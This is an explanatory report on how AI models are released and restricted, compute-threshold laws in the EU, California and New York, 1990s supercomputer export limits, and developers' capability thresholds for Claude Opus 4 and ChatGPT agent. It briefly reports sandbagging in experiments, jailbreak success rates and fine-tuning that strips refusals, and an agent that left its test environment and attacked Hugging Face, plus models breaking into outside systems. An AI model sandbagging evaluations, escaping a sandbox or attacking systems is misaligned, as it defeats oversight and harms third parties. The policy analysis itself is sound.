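# AI model capabilities and the rules governing release

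## How AI models are released and who can restrict them

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to a request. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company that trained it use it. Access ranges from a private arrangement with a few dozen firms to weights that anyone can download.

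Developers have mostly chosen the terms of release for their models themselves, as Solaiman (2023) observed in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. In June 2026 the US government began to set some of those terms. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new models made by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude assistant. Two weeks later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back its GPT-5.6 models at the White House's request, as part of a government vetting of AI products that O'Brien (2026) called unprecedented in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Such restrictions sometimes do indicate that a model is very capable. But officials and companies have many reasons to restrict a model, so the strength of that evidence depends on how often they restrict models with ordinary capabilities.

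### Forms of release

Solaiman ordered the release options along a gradient of six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses seven. Some of those distinctions, such as whether the training data comes with the model, matter little in disputes about access. Those disputes are about where the weights are stored and who may send requests to them, which leaves four main forms of release.

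Internal use means only the developer's own staff and systems run the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public.

In a limited release, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets selected users send requests. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. The company's Project Glasswing gave a chosen group of firms early access, while outside researchers could use only public models, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). A developer can also check users' credentials instead of drawing up a list of who gets access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber verifies the identity of security workers and gives them stronger cyber capabilities than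 ordinary users. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) places it midway between a closed and a public model. OpenAI has described extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

When a developer offers general access through a service, anyone who signs up can use the model in an app or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. The weights stay on the developer's servers. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for others to download.

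Only open-weight release is irreversible. A developer that runs the model itself can close an account, fix a flaw for every user at once or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this idea to Shevlane, who used the term "structured access" for providing capabilities through an interface so that the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Bengio and colleagues explain that once the weights are released, hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved the file can post it again. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because no single country can contain it.

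Even a hosted model's release cannot always be fully reversed. If the developer switches the model off, users still know about any software flaws it has already found for them. The developer also controls access only while the weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights, but they cite research suggesting that data centres may be unable to stop the best-resourced attackers.

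"Staged release" causes some confusion because it is used in two ways. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, so that each stage held back some capability. Bengio and colleagues use the term for opening a model to progressively larger groups, which restricts only access. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues with some justification that the term has become vaguer since GPT-2.

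### Capability, safeguards, uplift and risk

A model's capability is what it can do when nothing stops it. Its safeguards are the trained refusals, request filters and account monitoring that limit what users can get from it. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model under two sets of terms, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported.

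A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers still succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. A determined user can therefore get more from a model than its safeguards permit, though not necessarily everything it could do without them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separately scores a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to attack and the harmfulness of its answers. A knowledge score alone can overstate the danger, because a model may refuse to share the hazardous facts it has. Even a model that refuses nearly every request may still give usable instructions in the few cases where it answers.

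Uplift is how much a model helps someone beyond what they could already do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal advantage a determined user gains from a model over search engines, open documents and existing software. A model that recites a textbook has the book's knowledge but provides almost no uplift to anyone who owns a copy.

A model can be highly capable and still give its users little uplift. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. That summer Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned each novice to use either the internet alone or the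 internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 novices with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. A later pooled analysis estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a mild hindrance to substantial help. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so they do not explain the result, though trained refusals may have played some part. The trial had only nine completions and used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to current ones. It is still good evidence that a model can outperform experts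 on written tests without making novices competent in the laboratory.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats capability as neutral in itself and risk as the result of what people intend and do. A bank and a thief can both use the ability to find a flaw in the bank's software, so it matters who gets it first. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* models this case. A head start gives the bank time to repair flaws before an attack begins, although an attacker who expects the repairs will also hurry. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can add a great deal of risk in total, even if each model adds an acceptable amount to what already exists.

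A change in any of these may prompt a restriction. For example, if someone publishes a new jailbreak, the risk from a model rises even though its capability hasn't changed.

### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation gives a model a set of tasks under fixed conditions and records how many it completes. The conditions include the tools the model may use, the number of attempts it gets, and the number of tokens (word fragments) it may read and write before testers end the run. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited those capabilities.

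Breaking into a test network shows that a model can do so, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or a bad prompt. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do on the same tasks under better conditions.

How far a test score understates a model's ability depends partly on how much computing the tester pays for. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, with token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the point where published tests normally stop, and newer models generally reached higher scores when the budget was large.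 UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. On a medical benchmark, however, every model's score levelled off within its ordinary budget. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a real limit than one still rising when the test stops, although a poor test setup can also produce a plateau.

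The available tests could not measure the full capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI gave it 100 million tokens for a simulated network attack and found that its performance was still improving at that limit. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and could estimate only that it completed tasks of "at least 16 hours" half the time, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

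Giving a model more tokens in a test will not reveal its full capabilities if it deliberately underperforms. Researchers have observed this in experiments and call it sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalises the concern. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can also reproduce exactly the behaviour of a weaker model, so behavioural tests alone cannot set an upper bound on its capabilities unless it cooperates.

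Test scores can overstate the harm a model could do in the real world, even when the model is capable of scoring higher. Models can inflate their results on multiple-choice questions by finding shortcuts, and UK AISI cautions that its practice networks are easier targets than real ones.

### Who can impose a limit

Restrictions come from five main sources, and they bind in different ways.

- A developer's own choice binds only the developer, which can reverse it the same afternoon; it holds because the developer controls the servers.
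- A contract binds the parties that agreed to it, usually through a licence or a use policy, and the remedy for a breach is to end the service or go to court.
- A voluntary agreement with a government carries no legal penalty, so its force comes from whatever else the government might do.
- A statute binds every developer within its scope, whether or not the developer agrees. Not every duty that a statute imposes is a limit on access: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, for example, both require developers to share information about risks in certain cases, and that duty by itself keeps no one from using a model.
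- An export control forbids supply to foreign countries or foreign nationals without a licence. The June order against Anthropic covered "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", in the words that The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026) quoted.

Contracts can also restrict the government. On 5 June 2026 a national security directive required US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

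Voluntary and compulsory restrictions are less distinct than the list suggests. OpenAI agreed to the White House's request two weeks after the order against Anthropic, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reported. A company in that position has a legal right to refuse but strong reasons not to use it.

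### What a restriction is evidence of

To someone who knows nothing else about a model, hearing that it is restricted is evidence of high capability only if restrictions are more common among highly capable models than among the rest. The likelihood ratio here is the rate of restriction among highly capable models divided by the rate among the rest.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 10% exceed some danger level. Restrictions apply to 80% of the models that exceed it and 20% of those that do not.

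| Invented figures | Pass the danger level | Do not pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Unrestricted | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 restricted models, 80 exceed the danger level, or about 31%. Knowing that a model is restricted roughly triples the chance that it exceeds that level, up from 10%. But more than two-thirds of restricted models are below it, because there were so many more harmless models to begin with. The starting odds are 1 to 9, and the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. Multiplying them gives odds of 4 to 9, which is the same 31%.

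If restrictions applied to 40% of the harmless models instead of 20%, the ratio would drop to 2, and a restricted model would have an 18% chance of passing (80 out of 440). If they applied to 80% of both groups, the ratio would be 1, and the chance would stay at 10%.

The lack of a restriction is also informative. In the table, 20 of the 740 unrestricted models pass, or just under 3%. In the version with 40%, 20 of 560 do, or just under 4%. In that version, the lack of a restriction is a stronger sign than a restriction, because it cuts the odds to a third, while a restriction only doubles them. This reasoning applies only to models that people know about, since a dangerous model that its developer runs in secret won't be counted.

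The share of models in the group that pass matters as much as the likelihood ratio. If half pass, as might be true of the newest models from a few leading developers, a ratio of 4 gives a restricted model an 80% chance of passing. Any conclusion drawn from a model's restriction therefore depends on which models it is compared with.

Restrictions also tend to come in clusters, which makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Two independent restrictions, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the probability from 10% to 64%. If the second authority merely copied the first, the probability rises only to 31%. Likewise, when an official acts on a published test, someone who has already read the test learns nothing more about capability from the decision.

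A restriction is weaker evidence of a model's capability when people also restrict models for reasons that have little to do with ability. Some reasons are only partly related to it. Bengio and colleagues recount that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. This is easier to rule out for a less capable model, so such doubt is some evidence of capability, but much weaker evidence than a finding of danger. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's concern in June was a vaguely described risk that someone could get around the models' protections. That concern is more about the safeguards than the models' abilities, though people worry less about weak safeguards on a model that can do little harm.

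Governments may restrict models for political reasons that have little to do with capability. The Decoder named Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons as a likely factor in the June order, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Washington using economic coercion to regain control of frontier AI. Developers have older, commercial motives. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property among their reasons for withholding parts of their systems. Calling a product too dangerous for general sale also advertises it, though publicity is harder to document as a motive because no company will admit to it.

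Finally, a developer may restrict access because it lacks the computers to serve everyone. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes a model of 27 billion parameters, small by frontier standards, that is available only through a licence and a waiting list. It presents these restrictions as governance in proportion to capability, but also lists "infrastructure readiness" among the conditions for widening access.

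## Laws that use training compute as a measure of capability

Lawmakers who want stricter rules for the most capable AI models need a way to identify those models, ideally before they are finished. Most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set a threshold in law. The United States similarly limited computer exports by processing speed in the 1990s. Those limits have since ended, so their results are known.

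### Computer export limits in the 1990s

US officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, a speed they calculated from a machine's design. In 1992 any export above 195 MTOPS required a licence (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). From 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The third tier had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exports to these countries required a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian buyers. In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

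The worry behind the limits was real. Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to get 16 IBM computers and installed them at the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. Removing them took two years of negotiation.

By 1999 a desktop computer could exceed the lower limit. *Export Controls* (1999), a review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, lists manufacturers' estimates of their chips' performance. Motorola's 400 MHz G4 reached 2,469 MTOPS and AMD's 700 MHz Athlon 2,130, while Intel's fastest Pentium III reached 1,710.

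Apple released a new Power Mac with the G4 chip on 31 August 1999 and used the export rules to advertise it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*, the advertisement's voice-over announced that "a personal computer has been classified as a weapon" and added that Pentium PCs were harmless. Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"* describes tanks encircling the machine on screen.

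The Power Mac was never legally a weapon. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* explains that the law also covered civilian products that might add to a country's military potential, and that the Clinton administration had announced higher limits before Apple launched the computer. The civilian limit had already risen to 12,300 MTOPS in July, so a civilian in Moscow could lawfully buy a Power Mac if Apple gave notice and no department objected. Military buyers needed a licence until the start of 2000. Apple's "weapon" differed from Intel's "harmless" PC in speed, with the Pentium about 30% slower.

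| Date | Licence required for countries such as China and Russia above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilians |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilians (6,500 for military buyers from early 2000) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

Over the decade the limit rose almost a thousandfold, roughly doubling every year. Each increase required a new political decision. The 1999 increase followed months of lobbying by computer makers, and the Defense Department had refused to let the limits rise automatically, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*.

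The government's argument for raising the limits, as GAO summarised it, was that the faster computers were "so widely available that they are uncontrollable". The government had not found them to be safe. President Clinton's report to Congress concluded that computers at any level of performance could have significant military uses. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of just 958 MTOPS. GAO accepted that computers were getting faster, but complained that nobody had defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The 12,300 MTOPS limit was set to allow for machines with eight Intel processors, which had only gone on sale that summer and sold in much smaller numbers than simpler machines.

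Raising the limit did not fix the measure itself. A year later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because buyers could link cheap, uncontrolled machines into a cluster. Such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory stressed, however, that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect benchmark was better than none. The Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with another measure of speed, weighted teraflops, in the Federal Register rule *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

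### Counting the operations in a training run

MTOPS measured how fast a computer could work. Training compute measures how much work went into a model, however long it took. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are the numbers that make up its weights. For each token of training text, the computer performs two operations per parameter: it multiplies the parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total. It then performs about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

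Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run uses 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26. The same model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a close real-world match. The Austrian regulator RTR put its training at about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

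Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only those. If the 400-billion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters per token, its training would take 3.6×10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

The training compute counted under the law can also be larger than the formula's result. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

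### What the EU requires above 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to supply technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) lists the further duties: evaluating the model, testing it against attackers, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and securing it against theft and misuse.

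The compute threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can contest it with evidence about what the model can do, and the Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The law therefore uses compute as a proxy for capability.

A provider can release a model above the 10^25 threshold without advance approval. Under Article 93 of the Act, however, the Commission can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Earlier that year, EU lawmakers postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems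 to December 2027 but left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3 405B, have until August 2027 to comply, EUbusiness reported.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests, which covered safety and copyright. Earlier that summer, an agent running on two OpenAI models had left its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that three of its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests, according to cash.ch's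 *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Such requests can lead to a formal investigation, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In the same report Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, suggested that companies' warnings about their own systems might be partly marketing. She added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Her remark concerns what the company believes about the model, not how many operations were used to train it.

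The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), writing for the news service MLex in April, expected tens of models to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the Commission could change it by a delegated act, without approval from the full Parliament. In October 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* still gave the threshold as 10^25.

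### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not let the state block a release, even if the summaries describe serious risks.

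New York came closer to a direct limit. The original RAISE Act, which the governor signed on 19 December 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law removed this prohibition, along with a duty to hire an independent auditor every year. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, before the law's effective date of 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so the prohibition never applied to any model.

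New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same threshold as California's law, 10^26 operations. Before or when it deploys a frontier model, a developer must publish a report with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The developer cannot lawfully release the model without publishing this report, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to publish it. Large developers must also include risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. New York used to define large developers by compute but now defines them by revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The strictest requirements in both states therefore depend partly on the developer's revenue, which is a poor guide to what its model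 can do.

### Two withdrawn US rules

The 10^26 figure first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the Commerce Department on the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. It also covered operators of computing clusters with high-speed networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. The order did not let the government block a release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

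The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued a week before the revocation, went further. It required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to most countries. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The exemption resembles the reasoning of 1999, since there is little point in controlling something when anyone can download a better version. It would also have raised the effective limit automatically as open models improved, which the Defense Department had refused to accept for computers. The framework was the only one of these compute rules that directly restricted where a model could go, though foreign customers could still have used the models through an American company's servers. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing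 the framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

### The case for using compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before there is a model to test, so a regulator can ask for a risk assessment while the developer can still change its plans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this argument and adds that the rules burden few firms, because only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

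Measuring compute also doesn't require testers to know what to look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* objects that dangerous-capability tests overlook failures nobody has anticipated. A compute threshold at least catches a model whose dangerous ability no test covers, though it also catches models with no such ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds more modestly, as a compromise between what lawmakers care about and what they can measure.

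A count of operations is harder to dispute than a test score, which depends on prompts, tools and the testers' budget. But governments mostly rely on the developer to report the count accurately. Neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that some companies may not track the exact total. An error of 20% would not change whether the EU's duties apply to the example model, which is at 3.6 times the threshold, but it could for a model just under the threshold.

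### How far compute still predicts capability

Training compute is a good guide to capability when the differences in compute are large. For example, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP is unlikely to rival one built at the same time with 10^26. A language model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as developers add training compute, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* says this regularity is why compute is a reasonable proxy for capability.

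Compute is a much less reliable measure of capability when models are within a factor of ten or so of each other, as they often are near the legal thresholds. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. By DeepSeek's account, the underlying model used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, and the further training that produced R1 added comparatively little. Llama 3 405B, released six months earlier, used more than ten times as much compute and did worse on the same kinds of test. A strict 10^25 rule would therefore have covered Llama 3 405B but not R1. This is only one pair of models, and their developers used different training methods, but a fixed threshold does not adjust for better methods.

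One such method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer has a model attempt problems and adjusts it to favour successful attempts. It can teach a model to reason at length before answering. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that this extra training can raise performance significantly while using very little compute.

Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens of training text, at two operations per parameter per token, that would take 8×10^23 FLOP. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on that text would take another 1.2×10^23. Together, the two steps would use less than a tenth of the EU line. The small model could learn much, though not all, of what the large one can do, without the 3.6×10^25 FLOP that the large one needed.

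Fine-tuning by outsiders is also hard to regulate with compute thresholds. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the example model, a third is 1.2×10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, probably far more than anyone needs to remove its refusals, would take 2.4×10^21 FLOP, one five-thousandth of that. Such fine-tuning adds little capability but can remove most of the safeguards, and the compute rule would not cover it.

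Perhaps the largest gap is compute used at run time, when the finished model is working on a request. In UK AISI's hacking tests, the best models completed much longer tasks when they could use 50 million tokens. For the example model, that budget would take about 4×10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of its training compute. The user pays for that compute, long after the developer has reported the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute-threshold regimes and found that none imposes any duty based on run-time compute.

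Even if none of this were true, a fixed compute threshold would catch more ordinary models each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and California's threshold is only ten times the EU's. The claim that compute rules burden only a few companies was reasonable in 2025, but by April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the EU threshold.

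A compute threshold becomes weaker evidence of danger as more harmless models exceed it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones exceed a new threshold. The likelihood ratio is then 18, so exceeding the threshold is strong evidence of danger. If 60% of harmless models exceed it a few years later, the ratio falls to 1.5, even if 90% of dangerous models still do. The 1999 limit had reached a similar stage when ordinary desktop computers exceeded it.

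*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes estimating capability with a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and run-time compute. This would capture some of what training compute alone misses, but a developer cannot know before release how much run-time compute users will buy, so the estimate, unlike training compute, would not be available early. *Beyond Training* recommends keeping training compute as a first screen for models that need closer attention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using capability tests to adjust the compute threshold over time, which would also have helped with MTOPS. Some newer rules test capabilities directly instead of using compute, as US Executive Order 14409 does with its classified threshold for cyber capabilities.

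## Developers' own capability thresholds: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Developers also test capabilities directly, under their own safety policies. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each company picks a few dangers a model could increase, sets a capability threshold for each, and plans stricter safeguards for models that reach it. The thresholds are voluntary, although California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind.

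Anthropic first applied the stricter safeguards to a model in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI first did so that July, with ChatGPT agent. Neither company had established that its model was over the threshold.

### From a test result to a release decision

Anthropic and OpenAI both started with a worry specific enough to test, that someone with little training could use a model to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now sets the threshold at a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm.

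Developers can't directly test whether a model would help novices make a weapon, because that would mean helping them make one. Testers use substitutes, such as written questions about failed experiments, or trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. Company staff then weigh the results and decide whether the model is clearly below the threshold, over it, or too close to call.

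The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability threshold. If the model had passed the threshold, Anthropic had to add stronger safeguards and check that the model did not need even stronger ones. A model that Anthropic had not shown to be far enough below the threshold needed the same safeguards as one that had passed it. If those safeguards were not ready, the company had to hold the model back or find another way to reduce the risk.

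Someone outside the company who sees the stronger safeguards therefore cannot tell whether the model passed the threshold or the tests were inconclusive.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model before Opus 4 ran under ASL-2. Its safeguards included training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protecting the weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

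Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, which describes the model's testing before release, reports a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The control group's plans scored an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group's 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. Anthropic calculated the uplift as the ratio of the two scores, about 2.5, and judged this close enough to its level of concern that it could not rule out a need for ASL-3. A third group used Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released on the same day, and scored 42%. Anthropic kept that model at ASL-2.

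The 2.5-fold figure compares marks on written plans, so it doesn't mean that 2.5 times as many people would succeed in making a weapon. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial that summer, novices with leading AI models completed the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group. If the control group's true average were 38%, the top of its range, a score of 63% would be an uplift of only 1.7-fold. If it were 12%, the bottom, the uplift would be more than fivefold.

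Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections" of ASL-3. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them but expected that a later model might, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how it prepared them in advance. Launching the protections early also let the company improve them before it was sure they were needed. It said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

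The new safeguards limited what users could get from Opus 4, but anyone could still sign up. Classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers as they pass, blocked a narrow class of material about weapons. Anthropic aimed to block long, detailed help with making a weapon, not single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. It exempted some users from the classifiers. Slower, more powerful programs searched for jailbreaks afterwards, and Anthropic paid outsiders to find more.

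ASL-3 also included more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit gives security staff time to notice and stop a theft.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, could browse the web, run commands on a computer and draw on a user's other accounts. OpenAI's biology tests were mostly written questions on subjects such as the stages of producing a biological threat and how to fix failed virology experiments. The agent did about as well as o3 on the company's dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier without treating it as High.

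OpenAI's stricter treatment of the agent therefore did not reflect a jump in scores. The agent did have more tools than o3, and OpenAI had announced in June that it expected its coming models to reach the High level in biology. OpenAI described the decision as a precaution, writing that "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published the following month, contains almost the same sentence.

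Fortune (2025) reported the High classification as a finding that the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, described the decision more accurately in *Risky Business*, which praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification without waiting for definitive evidence of risk.

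Before this decision, OpenAI could argue that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. It could no longer rely on that argument for ChatGPT agent in biology, so its case for releasing the product depended on the safeguards working.

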